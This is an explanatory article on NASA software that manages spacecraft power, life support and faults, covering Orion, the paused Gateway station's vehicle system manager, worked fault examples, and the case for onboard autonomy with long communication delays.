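# AI-run vehicle systems in crewed spacecraft: how they work, and what is at risk when they replace crew judgement

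## What vehicle system management is and who does it today

Vehicle system management is the work of monitoring a spacecraft's power, air, heat, computers and propulsion, planning how to use them, sending the commands, and dealing with whatever breaks. On crewed missions, flight controllers on Earth have done most of this work. NASA engineers have been developing software that could do it on board instead. In the best-known description of the idea, Jeremy Frank, a computer scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center, wrote that vehicle system management uses AI to "turn the astronaut's spacecraft into a robot" (Frank 2019, *Artificial Intelligence*).

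Frank described software that would either operate a spacecraft while nobody is aboard or reduce the workload of the astronauts who are. Engineers call such software a vehicle system manager, or VSM. In an empty spacecraft, it takes over from controllers on the ground, so there is no crew judgement to replace. The harder questions arise when it makes decisions while people are living aboard. Frank treated it as one of three uses of AI in crewed spaceflight, alongside tools that help astronauts do mission control's work themselves and robots that assist the crew or stand in for them.

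### The four jobs of mission control

Frank divides the work that controllers do during a flight into monitoring, planning, execution and fault management.

Monitoring means knowing what state the spacecraft is in. Sensors produce a stream of raw readings, which controllers group into displays for each major system. One operator watches the power system, for instance, while another watches which way the craft is pointing.

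Planning means deciding what the spacecraft will do and when, usually days or weeks ahead. The International Space Station's solar arrays have to turn to collect sunlight, so one team plans their orientation. Another team plans the crew's day. The teams then merge the two plans and remove any conflicts before either takes effect.

Execution means sending each command and checking that it worked. Even routine tasks can be laborious. NASA tested an automated procedure for starting up and shutting down a single experiment rack on the station. The procedure issued 59 commands and monitored 236 items of data, work that otherwise fell to three flight controllers. When a step is assigned to an astronaut, execution also includes making sure that the astronaut has done it.

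Fault management begins with noticing that something is wrong. One electrical failure can trigger alarms in many devices at once, and controllers have to trace them back to a common cause. They then work out which equipment has lost power and, just as important, which functions still work but no longer have a backup. They usually have to make a new plan as a result, so the four jobs run as a loop.

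### Why the work has stayed on Earth

For more than 60 years NASA's crews have stayed within the Earth-Moon system, where radio signals arrive with almost no delay. Controllers on the ground don't need air, water or a seat on the rocket, and Frank writes that managing vehicle systems from there gave the agency smaller crews, simpler and lighter vehicles, and cheaper missions.

Distance weakens the case for this arrangement. In one set of trials that Frank describes, NASA simulated missions in a mock-up of a deep-space habitat, with communication delays of up to 5 seconds for the Moon, 50 seconds for a near-Earth asteroid and 300 seconds for Mars. Workload generally rose with the delay for both the crew and the controllers. Software for planning and fault management reduced workload for both groups and made it easier for them to coordinate. Delays on real missions are physically unavoidable,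 and a controller who hears about a fault minutes late can't manage it during those minutes.

The other difficulty is dormancy, a period when a spacecraft built for people has nobody aboard. If the link to Earth fails then, nobody can close a valve. Even with a crew aboard, mission control can hand over only some of its work, because four people can't do everything a large ground team does.

### Automation, autonomy and piloting

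Automation means that a machine does something a person could do. Autonomy, in NASA's usage, means that a spacecraft can operate without help from Earth, whether its crew or its software does the work. A spacecraft can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, when a controller in Houston starts a script that powers up an experiment rack on the space station, the station uses automation but still depends on the ground.

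Another trial on the station used the opposite arrangement. Astronauts gained autonomy by taking over the management of a water-quality analyser and a set of non-critical laptops from ground teams for seven months. Software served as a decision aid. It monitored the equipment, diagnosed faults and proposed plans, but left the action to the astronauts, who acted on 22 occasions. Frank reports an 88% success rate for crew and software together on the analyser.

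Frank uses "AI" broadly, to mean computing techniques that mimic functions people perform. A VSM is unlike a chatbot, because most of the techniques in the paper reason from models and rules that engineers wrote by hand. Only a few involve a learned component, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data.

Flying a spacecraft is different from running its systems. Flying covers guidance, docking and landing, while running the systems covers electricity, breathable air and temperature. Crews can lose control of either, but flying also depends on the systems. On Orion, NASA's capsule for lunar missions, eight power and data units connect the flight computers to the rest of the vehicle. According to NASA's *Avionics and Software*, these units control the power to every component and operate the valves, heaters and thrusters. An astronaut steering by hand therefore still relies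 on the electronics and software that run everything else, and the hand controller would be of little use if they stopped responding.

### What flies with crews now

Orion relies heavily on conventional automation. Its main flight computers hold more than 750,000 lines of code, which operate all the spacecraft's systems, from propulsion to temperature control. Four computer modules continually check their operations. If one finds a mismatch, perhaps because of radiation, it stops sending commands, resets, gets the current state from the others and rejoins them, all within 22 seconds. If all four fail, a different computer with independently written software takes over, and it can complete a re-entry on its own. The crew can switch to manual operation at any time.

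Some of this counts as autonomy in NASA's sense. Orion has an emergency system for getting home without contact with Earth. The system's camera photographs the Earth and the Moon, and software works out the capsule's position from their size and place in the picture. NASA describes the avionics at length without mentioning AI or machine learning, and conventional automation can perform every function the agency lists.

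Two other American capsules, SpaceX's Crew Dragon and Boeing's Starliner, were built to carry astronauts to the station. Both can dock automatically and have manual controls as a backup. The software that runs their power and life support is probably conventional automation, but this is an inference because less information about it is public.

The station depends heavily on people in control rooms. Its main tool for onboard automation is Timeliner, a scripting language close to English that lets engineers write down the decisions a controller would make. Frank notes that NASA has used it extensively for experiments and some other activities. Timeliner follows its scripts and does not learn. AI has been used on the station mostly in trials, such as the one with the water analyser, and in Astrobee, a free-flying robot that plans its own path and recognises images. The analyser trial included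 an anomaly detector trained on records of earlier runs. Its alerts led to no direct action, the crews generally disregarded them, and NASA left the detector out of later demonstrations.

### The claim that AI ran Artemis II

In April 2026, Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon in Orion, and some coverage credited AI. *AI in Space Exploration*, an article on the website of the software company ELEKS, presents the mission as the point where AI becomes the main system keeping a crewed spacecraft safe and on course. AI Magazine's *The AI Steering Wheel Behind Artemis II* (2026) calls AI a "silent co-pilot".

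NASA's own statements instead describe ground controllers operating Orion. The flight plan in NASA's *Artemis II Press Kit* had the astronauts pilot Orion by hand near the rocket's spent upper stage, then return control to mission controllers in Houston. NASA said flight controllers would operate the spacecraft and send it commands, while dozens of engineers monitored it from a nearby evaluation room. In FOX Weather's *NASA unveils Artemis II evaluation room ahead of expected lunar mission*, Trey Perryman, one of the leads on the Orion mission, said more bluntly that controllers do the flying and call on the evaluation room for engineering help. NASA later counted more than 300 people who had supported the flight from that room. The press kit listed an expected gap of 30 to 50 minutes behind the Moon, when no controller could reach the craft. Orion's automated system can operate through such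 a loss of communication, and the crew was aboard throughout.

The claims have some basis in ground testing. Lockheed Martin, which builds Orion, used an AI tool from the Japanese company NEC to analyse data from the capsule's tests. In four hours, the tool took readings from nearly 150,000 sensors and built a model of how the vehicle normally behaves, made up of more than 22 billion relationships between them. Engineers can compare later tests against that model to look for irregularities. No human analyst could match the scale of this analysis, and it bears on the vehicle's safety, but it is used in testing rather than in flight. Lockheed Martin (2021) listed faster detection of anomalies during human-rated missions among its future plans, and Lockheed Martin's *Swiftly gaining holistic views of space systems with AI* (2022) still described uses in design, production and testing.

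A newer NASA tool comes closer to operations. In *The Role of AI in JSC Engineering*, Wang and Delgado describe a digital assistant for the engineers who look after Orion's flight software from the evaluation room. It uses several large language models to search flight rules and problem records, and is meant to help the engineers diagnose and troubleshoot problems. It advises people in Houston and has no role in commanding the spacecraft. None of these accounts from NASA and Lockheed Martin describes AI as being in charge of flying Orion or running its systems.

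### Gateway, the station that was meant to look after itself

Gateway was the project that would have put a VSM on a spacecraft built for people. NASA and its partners planned to place this small station in orbit around the Moon. Astronauts would arrive in Orion, transfer to a lander and go down to the surface. *The Gateway Program as Part of NASA's Plans for Human Exploration* describes initial crewed missions of 30 days. The station would be empty the rest of the time, which RE-WORK, a conference organiser that interviewed NASA's Julia Badger about the project, put at 11 months of the year. The International Space Station, by contrast, always has a crew.

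This schedule led to the unusual requirement that Gateway be able to operate with nobody aboard for up to 21 days without any communication from the ground. Anderson and Badger (2024), in *Gateway Autonomy for Enabling Deep Space Exploration*, give three reasons for this autonomy: long communication outages when Earth could not intervene, practice for the delays of interplanetary travel, and lower running costs. In the interview, Badger gave the example of a battery whose actual charge stops matching the software's model of it. An AI agent could reschedule power use immediately, without waiting for a controller to notice. Badger's larger worry was that people fail to anticipate everything that can go wrong in a complicated system. Controllers now make up for that by improvising, but they could not do so for an empty station that was out of contact.

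NASA planned to deliver these capabilities in stages. The VSM would have launched with full fault management, but with only enough planning ability to keep the vehicle safe. A later version would have been able to continue normal operations for 21 days, even with equipment failing. The VSM project held its critical design review in September 2023 and was aiming for a test readiness review in December 2024.

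On 24 March 2026 NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman announced that the agency was pausing Gateway indefinitely to concentrate on a base on the lunar surface (The Planetary Society, *'Ignition'*, 2026). Carlos Garcia-Galan, a former senior manager of the programme, said that Gateway was still relevant to later exploration but "not required to accomplish our primary objectives" (quoted in The Space Review). None of the stated reasons concerned the autonomy software, but the hardware had problems. In April NASA ordered work on the habitation module, HALO, to stop. By then the contract had reached $1.9 billion and a subcontractor had found corrosion throughout the module's main structure. The NASA Office of Inspector General estimates in *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) that Gateway would not have been operational before 2032.

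NASA now plans to send the station's power and propulsion module to Mars on an uncrewed mission, according to Moon Monday's *Ignition, not yet liftoff, of NASA's ambitious Artemis Moonbase plan*. Northrop Grumman, the contractor for HALO, is turning that module's technology into three demonstration missions to the lunar surface. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* reports that the company wants these missions to mature capabilities for use on the Moon, including autonomy, but the company's description doesn't name the VSM. The VSM was software for the whole station, and NASA's own engineers helped develop it, so "autonomy" may well refer to something else here.

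It is harder to establish what has become of the VSM. Work on it was continuing right up to the pause. On 11 March 2026, Matta and Carbone presented a tool for testing flight software in *Simulink-Flight Software Bridge for Model Based Testing* (2026), and Matta's job title was still lead for the VSM's verification tools. Ohi, Aaseng and colleagues, including Frank, were listed to give a talk, *Implementation of Data-Driven Fault Recovery Actions for Gateway Vehicle Systems Manager* (2026), at a workshop on 23 to 26 March, the same week as Isaacman's announcement. It was about how the VSM should respond to an unexpected loss of contact with Earth, the situation the 21-day requirement was written for.

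NASA does not appear to have said publicly whether it has shelved the VSM, transferred it to the Moon Base or kept a team working on it. The software never flew on Gateway because Gateway never launched. If parts of the code are used in the Mars mission or the lunar demonstrations, they will first run on spacecraft without a crew.

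## How a vehicle system manager works, step by step

*Development and Testing of a Vehicle Management System* (Aaseng, Frank and colleagues, 2018) describes a prototype VSM that ran a simulated space habitat with no crew during a multi-day test at NASA's Johnson Space Center. The easiest way to understand how the prototype worked is to follow one fault through it.

The fault came during a 55-minute eclipse, a period in shadow when solar arrays produce nothing and the habitat runs on two batteries. Five minutes in, the switch connecting one battery to the rest of the power system failed in the open position. The battery still worked, but the habitat could no longer use half of its stored energy. The VSM had to identify the fault, work out what the habitat could still run, and produce a plan that would last until the eclipse ended.

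### From sensor readings to test results

The programs in the prototype exchange information over a message bus, a shared channel on which each program publishes messages and subscribes to the ones it needs. The bus is part of the core Flight System, a reusable software framework originally developed by NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Gateway's flight software was built on the same framework, and NASA teams were working to certify it to Class A, the standard that Gateway's systems had to meet for astronaut safety.

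In the system Frank describes, the hardware publishes its currents, pressures and temperatures. Fault-management programs read these and publish their findings to the planner and the executive. The executive then publishes commands, which the hardware carries out. Three flight computers run identical copies of the flight software. A voting program compares their messages and passes on the version most of them agree on, so a single corrupted message doesn't reach the equipment.

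A program called the fault detector turns the raw readings into test results. Each test checks for one abnormal condition, such as a voltage below its limit, and the result is pass, fail or unknown. The detector marks a test as unknown when a sensor it relies on may have failed, so that a broken sensor isn't mistaken for a broken pump. A reading far outside the possible range suggests a short circuit or a broken wire. A reading that never changes is also suspicious, because most working sensors fluctuate a little. The detector also suppresses tests that don't apply at the time, such as a check for low pressure behind a pump that is meant to be off.

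### From test results to a cause

The next program looks for a cause using TEAMS-RT, a commercial diagnostic tool that works from a model of the spacecraft. The model lists the components, the ways each one can fail, the connections between them, and the tests that each failure would affect. Once a second, TEAMS-RT compares the latest test results with this model. It marks as suspected every failure that could have caused a failed test, and rules out every failure that a passed test would have revealed.

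*Integrating Planning, Diagnosis, and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management* (Aaseng, Do and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a pump that gets electricity from a power supply through a distribution unit. One test checks whether power enters the unit, another whether power leaves it, and a third whether the pump turns. The first row below is the paper's example. The other two rows are invented results that follow the same rules.

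| Power enters unit | Power leaves unit | Pump turns | Cleared | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Power supply, distribution unit | Pump |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | Power supply | Distribution unit, which alone explains both failures |
| Pass | Unknown | Fail | Power supply | Distribution unit or pump |

Engineers call the two suspects in the bottom row an ambiguity group. TEAMS-RT reports the smallest set of failures that could explain the results, but it can't distinguish between the two without more data. Another procedure or a manual test might identify the actual failure, and with a crew aboard, someone could inspect the pump.

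In the habitat test, the engineers could imitate a stuck switch by sending a hidden command that moved the switch without leaving the usual record. Both the diagnostic software and the power system's own controller could then identify the unexpected change as a fault.

TEAMS-RT can only represent discrete conditions, such as a switch that is open or closed. The prototype therefore included a second tool, the Hybrid Diagnosis Engine (HyDE), which also handles quantities that vary continuously. Its model is a diagram of the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. Opening a valve, for instance, should make the pressure in a tank fall at a certain rate. If the pressure falls much faster, HyDE searches for a failure that fits the readings, such as a leak. HyDE is more powerful than TEAMS-RT but needs more computing time.

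### Anomaly detection

TEAMS-RT and HyDE can only find failures that engineers have included in their models. Anomaly detection avoids this limit by learning what normal operation looks like. In an early VSM demonstration, the learned component was anomaly detection for batteries.

A program called the Inductive Monitoring System groups similar sets of readings from earlier, healthy runs into clusters. It then measures how far each new set of readings is from every cluster. In the original version, a set too far from all of the clusters counted as an anomaly. A later addition, the Meta-Monitoring System, replaced this fixed cut-off with a probability. It calculates how the distances were spread in the training data and raises an alarm when a new distance is too unlikely.

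Suppose a healthy battery is at 25°C when it delivers 10 amps and at 35°C when it delivers 20. A reading of 35°C at 10 amps would pass a simple check on either sensor, because each value is normal on its own. But the combination is far from both clusters of healthy readings, and the battery may be overheating.

An alarm of this kind does not identify a cause. It may also go off the first time the spacecraft does something harmless that is not in the training records. This may be why astronauts ignored the alerts in the water-analyser trial.

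### What the fault takes away

Once the software has identified the cause of a fault, another program, the Fault Impacts Reasoner, works out the consequences by following the connections in the model outwards from the failed component. It finds which parts have lost their function because they depended entirely on that component, and which still work through a second route but have lost redundancy, so that one more failure could stop them.

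The stuck switch shows why the software tracks broken parts separately from lost functions. Only the switch was broken, but it made the healthy battery's energy unavailable. Replacing the battery would not have helped.

Aaseng and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that when the executive replanned in the earlier habitat test, it used the diagnosis but not the Fault Impacts Reasoner's analysis of consequences. The later Gateway prototype connected the executive to the Reasoner.

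### Making a new plan

The habitat's power system had its own controller, which could react to an electrical fault without waiting for the VSM. Every five minutes, the controller sent the VSM a forecast of the power and energy available over the next two hours. The VSM replied with a schedule showing which loads, or pieces of equipment that draw power, would be on in each five-minute period. It also ranked the loads in the order the controller should switch them off in an emergency.

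When the battery switch failed, the controller could therefore use its existing ranking. It switched off two life-support fans and an atmosphere monitor, which together drew 1,100 watts (W), and reported the fault and the remaining energy to the VSM.

That was not enough, because the other ten loads drew about 1,308 W, or 1,199 watt-hours (Wh) over a full 55-minute eclipse, and the remaining battery could supply only 1,134 Wh before its charge fell below the 70% limit. The next load in the ranking was a 200 W experiment rack, which contained a specimen freezer and could not stay off for more than 30 minutes. The planner scheduled it to be off for exactly 30 minutes. This saved 100 Wh and reduced the total to about 1,099 Wh, leaving the battery roughly 35 Wh above its limit.

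To find such schedules, the planner uses SCIP, an open-source program for problems in which many yes-or-no choices have to satisfy a set of constraints. In simplified form, the energy constraint is

Σ Pᵢtᵢ ≤ E

where Pᵢ is the power that load i draws, tᵢ is the time it spends switched on, and E is the energy available. Other constraints limit the power at any one moment or tie loads together. Two machines that recover oxygen and hydrogen from the crew's carbon dioxide, for example, had to be on or off together, and both had to rest for 15 minutes after 100 minutes of work. The planner runs again every five minutes, or as soon as a fault changes the situation.

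The software had an easier job than the planning teams in mission control, because all of the activities in the test were known in advance and it only had to decide when each would happen. It also plans only two hours ahead, so it can't avoid a shortage three hours away. Aaseng and colleagues wanted later versions to plan up to 24 hours ahead.

The ranking is also questionable. It put the experiment rack above the fans and the atmosphere monitor, which may be acceptable in an empty habitat but would be a strange choice with people breathing the air. SCIP uses whatever priorities engineers give it and does not assess them.

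### Sending the commands

The executive carries out the plan. The prototype's executive was PLEXIL, a language and accompanying program that NASA developed with Carnegie Mellon University. Engineers can use it to write plans that include responses to unexpected events. PLEXIL always produces the same result from the same sequence of inputs, which makes its behaviour easier to check.

During the battery fault, PLEXIL received the new energy forecast, called the planner and sent the revised schedule to the power controller, which did the switching. On a spacecraft with more complicated equipment, an executive would also send commands to individual systems and confirm that each command had worked before sending the next. If a command failed, the readings would change, the tests would produce new results and the process would begin again. In a separate scenario, the engineers reconnected the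 battery to check that the software would recognise the repair as well as the fault.

### An invented example with a crew aboard

The habitat was empty, so the test did not show how the same method would perform with people inside. The following example and all its numbers are invented.

A crewed spacecraft enters a 55-minute eclipse with 3,300 Wh of usable energy in three identical battery strings. Its avionics draw 600 W, the fans 400 W, carbon dioxide removal 900 W, the heaters 700 W and a scientific payload 800 W. The total is 3,400 W, or 3,117 Wh over the eclipse. One battery string fails as the eclipse begins.

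The rules allow the planner to switch off the payload for as long as necessary and carbon dioxide removal for up to 30 minutes. Everything else has to stay on.

| Situation | Available (Wh) | Needed (Wh) | Difference (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three strings working | 3,300 | 3,117 | 183 spare |
| One string lost | 2,200 | 3,117 | 917 short |
| Payload off | 2,200 | 2,383 | 183 short |
| Carbon dioxide removal also off for 15 minutes | 2,200 | 2,158 | 42 spare |

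With the payload off, the spacecraft is still 183 Wh short. Carbon dioxide removal draws 900 W, so it has to stop for at least 183 ÷ 900 hours, or 12.2 minutes. A planner that works in five-minute periods would round this up to 15 minutes, which is half the permitted time, and the plan satisfies every constraint.

Suppose the engineers calculated the 30-minute limit for four astronauts at rest, but two of them are exercising. If each of the two breathes out four times as much carbon dioxide as a person at rest, the crew's total output rises from four units to ten. The gas then takes 12 minutes instead of 30 to reach the level used to set the limit. Even the shortest pause that would save the battery is now slightly too long, and nothing in the planner's model would show this.

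Engineers could reduce this risk by giving the planner the exercise timetable, or by tightening the limit so that it always assumes hard exercise, although a tighter limit might leave no workable plan. A carbon dioxide reading would eventually fail a test and trigger replanning, but by then the battery would hold less charge and the air would be worse.

A simpler solution is for the astronauts to stop exercising. The planner doesn't have this option because it can only switch equipment on or off. But the astronauts might not know that the battery was 183 Wh short, and they probably wouldn't work out a safe schedule as quickly as the software could.

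### What the habitat test covered

The system in the habitat test was smaller than its published figures make it sound. The VSM managed 13 loads and monitored 208 readings, 128 from the power system and 80 from life support. It could detect 159 faults, 152 of them electrical. Its plans had 312 steps, but each step was just the state of one of the 13 loads in one of 24 five-minute periods.

The engineers ran eight scenarios. Two had no faults, one in sunlight and one in eclipse, and checked for false alarms. Three tested the flight computers by removing one, cutting power to two, or injecting corrupted data. The others were the battery fault, its repair, and a failure in the machine that recovers hydrogen from methane. That last failure also meant shutting down the healthy reactor that made the methane, because it had nowhere to store the gas. Aaseng and colleagues reported that every program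 worked as intended in every scenario.

This was good evidence that the parts could work together, which took considerable effort to achieve because teams had developed many of them separately over many years. It was weaker evidence of how the system would perform on a real spacecraft. Every load was either fully on or fully off, whereas real fans and heaters have several settings. The engineers chose the simulated loads' energy figures to create interesting problems, and the faults they injected did not cover everything that could go wrong. Only the fault detection and diagnosis programs ran on the three flight computers, while the planner, the executive and the Fault Impacts Reasoner ran on an ordinary Linux computer. Frank reports that the team later scaled the system up to 24 loads and about 50 operational constraints.

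### Orion's caution and warning system

The same diagnostic technology has worked with a much larger model, that of Orion. The Advanced Caution and Warning System, or ACAWS, combines the fault detector, TEAMS-RT and the Fault Impacts Reasoner. NASA tested it on simulated faults and on data from Orion's first test flight, from before launch until after landing.

That version of ACAWS was a decision aid that could recognise about 3,500 failure modes, from bad sensors to the loss of major components. It ran on a laptop, monitored around 2,500 readings and updated its diagnosis every second. Flight controllers who evaluated it thought that, with enough training, it would help them understand failures faster and respond more accurately.

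The team later adapted ACAWS as the fault-management part of a VSM and moved it to the kind of embedded computer spacecraft carry. By 2019 the Orion model had grown to about 5,000 faults, more than 30 times as many as the habitat's, so Frank considered it the more useful stress test. The Orion work showed that diagnosis could scale, but it did not include a planner, so it did not test whether replanning could scale as far.

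### Replanning an engine burn

A prototype for Gateway addressed a harder planning problem. In the scenario Aaseng and colleagues described in 2023, the station is due to change its orbit with a four-minute burn of its main engine. If that engine becomes unavailable before ignition, a set of weaker engines must be used instead, and the burn takes an hour.

The main engine has two separate control paths. When a fault appears in one, a coordinating program called the mission manager first treats it as temporary. It has the executive run a recovery procedure, such as opening and closing a switch, and checks whether the fault clears. After three failed attempts, it treats the fault as permanent. It also waits for the readings to settle before it works out the consequences, because two temporary faults at once could look like the loss of the engine.

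If only one path has failed, the engine has lost redundancy but still works, and the original plan stands. If both have failed, the mission manager changes one line of the planning problem. The engines now stop 60 minutes after ignition instead of four:

t(stop) = t(ignition) + 4 becomes t(stop) = t(ignition) + 60

Much of the schedule moves as a result. The burn has to take place during a period called a thermal excursion, which can last no more than two hours, and the next excursion can't begin until ten hours after the first ends. Two later payload tasks need that second excursion. It could start as early as 604 minutes after ignition with the main engine, but no earlier than 660 minutes with the backup engines.

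The new plan also depends on what the spacecraft has already done. The original plan switches off the main engine's heaters 20 minutes before ignition. If the engine fails before then, the planner can delete that step, but if the heaters are already off, it has to keep the step and extend it until the longer burn ends.

The planner also has to choose between preferences when it can't satisfy them all. In the published example, engineers preferred to run one payload task while a 70-metre antenna on Earth was in view, and to run it before another task. They gave the order more weight, so the planner kept the order, moved the first task out of the antenna's window, and dropped the data transmission that depended on it. It used lp_solve, a different solver from the one in the habitat test, but both planners work by satisfying all of the constraints and then scoring as highly as possible on the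 preferences.

The prototype produced the correct plan in all seven scenarios in the paper. NASA reported roughly a dozen successful variations in the burn-replanning demonstration. Gateway's VSM design team attended the demonstration, and NASA planned to start bringing the technology into the programme in fiscal year 2022.

The prototype repaired an existing plan, which is easier than writing a new one. Its backup engines never failed. More importantly, the engineers used a model in which every fault had a unique diagnosis and every test result was known, so the ambiguity group in the pump example would have been outside its scope. Engineers could write a recovery procedure for every possible group of suspects, but Aaseng and colleagues warned that the number of combinations becomes formidable. They suggested basing the response on what the spacecraft has lost, whatever the cause, although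 someone would still have to write a response for each loss.

The rules also contained a judgement about risk. The prototype stayed with the main engine after losing one of its two control paths. A cautious flight director might switch to the backup engines at that point, while there is still time to prepare. The paper mentions switching early as a possible extension. A future VSM could follow either policy, but someone would have to choose one before the flight.

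### Gateway's hierarchy of managers

A single program handling every valve and switch on a space station would be very hard to build and test. Gateway's engineers planned to divide the work among several levels of software. The VSM was at the top, and below it each module had its own Module System Manager, which oversaw subsystems such as power and life support. *Gateway Autonomy for Enabling Deep Space Exploration* describes a strict hierarchy for information and decisions, intended to avoid the complexity that spreading the reasoning across many programs would otherwise add.

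Each level is designed to handle what it can and pass the rest up. *A Distributed Hierarchical Framework for Autonomous Spacecraft Control* (Badger, Strawser and Claunch, 2019) gives the example of a tripped circuit that cuts power to an atmosphere monitor. The life-support software detects that the monitor has stopped, but lacks the data to determine whether it is broken or has only lost power. The power software detects the tripped circuit. Both report to the manager of the habitat module, which has the information to connect the two events. The manager then commands the life-support software to stand by while the power software tries to restore the circuit.

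If the circuit keeps tripping because a payload on it is drawing too much current, the module manager can turn off the payload and order another reset. If the trouble began with the solar arrays, which are on a different module, the problem goes up to the VSM. The subsystems never exchange data directly, only through the level above, so the life-support software needs to record only that it depends on something else, and the module manager records what that is.

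Badger and colleagues ran two simulated experiments with this arrangement. In the first, Orion was approaching to dock when the atmosphere monitor lost power. A flight rule required the approach to pause at certain points if the habitat's air was unacceptable. The VSM paused the approach, had the faulty payload switched off, and resumed the docking once the monitor was working again. No subsystem could have managed this alone, because the decision involved power, air and an arriving spacecraft.

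The second experiment used a slower fault. Coolant leaked into the cabin and raised the humidity, and the system responded by gradually raising the temperature. This made the heaters work harder, and during an eclipse the extra demand could expose battery cells that were already deteriorating. Two programs tracked long-term trends in coolant level and battery power. Badger and colleagues say only that the framework worked as expected in both experiments, so the experiments are better evidence that the design is feasible than that it is reliable.

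The hierarchy has weak points where separately built systems meet. Different companies and countries were building Gateway's modules, and the VSM team had to develop its software against simplified versions of the other managers. Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger, in *Adding a Verification View for Autonomous Real-Time Architecture*, acknowledge the risk of unexpected behaviour when the real managers were combined. The team hoped to reduce this risk with formal contracts between managers. Cargo vehicles posed another problem because NASA bought them as a service and did not want to dictate their design. According to Anderson, Fuller and Olansen (2023), in *Gateway at the Crossroads of Sustainable Lunar Exploration*, this meant the VSM could not treat a cargo vehicle's batteries and data storage as shared resources, which reduced the recovery options it could carry out by itself.

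The arrival of a crew would have changed how much the VSM did. The design had to support everything from full autonomy to manual control by astronauts, so Badger and colleagues proposed an "autonomy dial". The dial would affect only the parts of the software that issue commands and take action, while monitoring, analysis and planning would always continue. For instance, the communications system might run itself while the spacecraft was empty, but the crew might control it during a critical manoeuvre such as entering orbit around Mars.

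## The case for letting the spacecraft run itself

The "autonomy dial" proposed for Gateway would have let a crew choose how much to leave to the software, but the proposal didn't settle what the normal setting should be. One option is full autonomy, with the VSM running the spacecraft's systems whether or not anyone was aboard, so that astronauts could concentrate on the mission.

Most of the arguments for letting the spacecraft run itself come from NASA's autonomy engineers, although their own proposals usually keep a role for the crew. Badger (2018), in *Robotics and Autonomy*, gives three reasons for autonomy: a spacecraft is a complex system of other systems, it produces more data than its radio link can carry, and its "critical functions have short time to effect". NASA's Alonso Vera (2025), in *From Space to Street*, says more cautiously that onboard systems should "automate as much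 as safely possible" and work with the crew and the ground on the rest.

These engineers focus mainly on running a spacecraft's systems. For flying, the nearest equivalent is SpaceX, whose Crew Dragon docks automatically, with manual controls as a backup. The amount of manual control its Starship lunar lander should have is also in dispute. Crew Dragon's design shows what SpaceX is willing to automate, but not that the company wants crews to have no say.

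### Mars is too far away for urgent help

A radio signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits, according to Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch*. A question and its answer therefore take 8 to 48 minutes, even if nobody on Earth stops to think. Earth can help with a fault only if

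2d + w ≤ T

where d is the one-way delay, w is the time controllers spend working on the problem, and T is the time before the fault does serious harm.

Suppose T is ten minutes. When Mars is at its closest, controllers would have two minutes to understand the fault and send instructions. Once the one-way delay passes five minutes, the instructions arrive too late even if controllers reply instantly. In practice they would need longer. Buckland, Parisi and colleagues (2022), in *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*, allow about 15 minutes, which gives these totals:

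| One-way delay (minutes) | Round trip (minutes) | Reply arrives after (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 23 |
| 20 | 40 | 55 |
| 24 | 48 | 63 |

Other NASA researchers use a slightly lower range of delays, 3 to 22 minutes, which makes little difference.

Real missions produce deadlines this short. Dobrijevic (2026), in *'Cabin leak suspected'*, reports that the Artemis II crew received a warning of a possible cabin leak 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn. Had this happened near Mars, a reply that took controllers 15 minutes to prepare would have arrived after the burn, however close Mars was to Earth. Eurasia Review also points out that a command that was right when Earth sent it may be wrong when it arrives, because the spacecraft has since changed.

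In December 2013 a cooling pump on the space station shut itself down because its loop had become too cold, which put about half of the station's equipment at risk of overheating. Controllers began trying to recover the pump within minutes. In *Extreme Problem Solving II*, Parisi, McTigue and colleagues (2022) worked out what the same fault would mean on a ship travelling to Mars, with a 20-minute communication delay.

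The crew would have to make sense of more than 30 alarms in the first half hour. They would have to start restoring the cooling almost immediately and decide which equipment to switch off. They would also have to discover that a jammed valve was still letting dangerously cold fluid into the loop. If they missed this, the fluid could freeze a heat exchanger and cause an ammonia leak.

This is a good argument for making urgent decisions on board, but it doesn't follow that software should make them. Parisi and colleagues gave the decisions to the crew, with software to combine sensor readings and spot unusual ones. They concluded that machines will not replace human innovation. In *Information Systems for Crew-Led Operations Beyond Low-Earth Orbit*, McTigue, Panontin and colleagues propose displays that would help astronauts reason more like flight controllers.

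The crew-led approach also has problems. Astronauts have about as much display space as a single laptop, and onboard computers built to survive radiation can be years or even decades behind those on Earth. Still, anyone who wants the VSM in charge has to show that it would deal with the jammed valve better than four astronauts using the same data, however long the delay is.

### Long silences

Around the Moon, the delay is a few seconds at most, but a spacecraft can still lose contact altogether. On 6 April 2026 Artemis II passed behind the Moon, which blocked its radio signals. According to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 6*, the planned gap lasted 41 minutes, from 6:44 to 7:25 p.m. Eastern time. Orion made its closest approach to the Moon at 7:00 and reached its greatest distance from Earth at 7:02, while nobody in Houston could see its data or send it a command.

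The mission's commander, Reid Wiseman, later described a moment of "real fear" on the far side of the Moon. Live Science's *'We're never going to come home'* reports that he saw Orion had gone farther from Earth than Houston had predicted. NASA's timings suggest that this happened during the gap, when the crew couldn't ask Houston about it. But Wiseman needed an explanation more than a new decision-maker, and a better display might have given him that explanation.

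Orion lost contact again four days later, when plasma surrounded the capsule during re-entry, as Eurasia Review describes. Conventional automation and a crew were enough to get through both gaps in contact. But some responses during re-entry have to be ready in advance, because a falling capsule can't stop and wait for contact to return, as a rover usually can.

Communication gaps at Mars would be much longer. *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, Higbee and colleagues, 2018) considers a ship that waits in orbit around Mars while its crew works on the surface. For two to three weeks, the Sun would lie between Earth and Mars and allow little or no communication. That is roughly 500 to 740 times as long as the Artemis II gap. At other times, the ship would be out of contact with Earth for about one hour of each two-hour orbit.

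A spacecraft can get through 41 minutes by following a plan that people wrote beforehand. Over three weeks, equipment is more likely to fail and the plan may stop making sense, which is a stronger reason to carry a planner on board. But if the ship has a crew, one of them could still approve the planner's proposals.

### Four people and a control room

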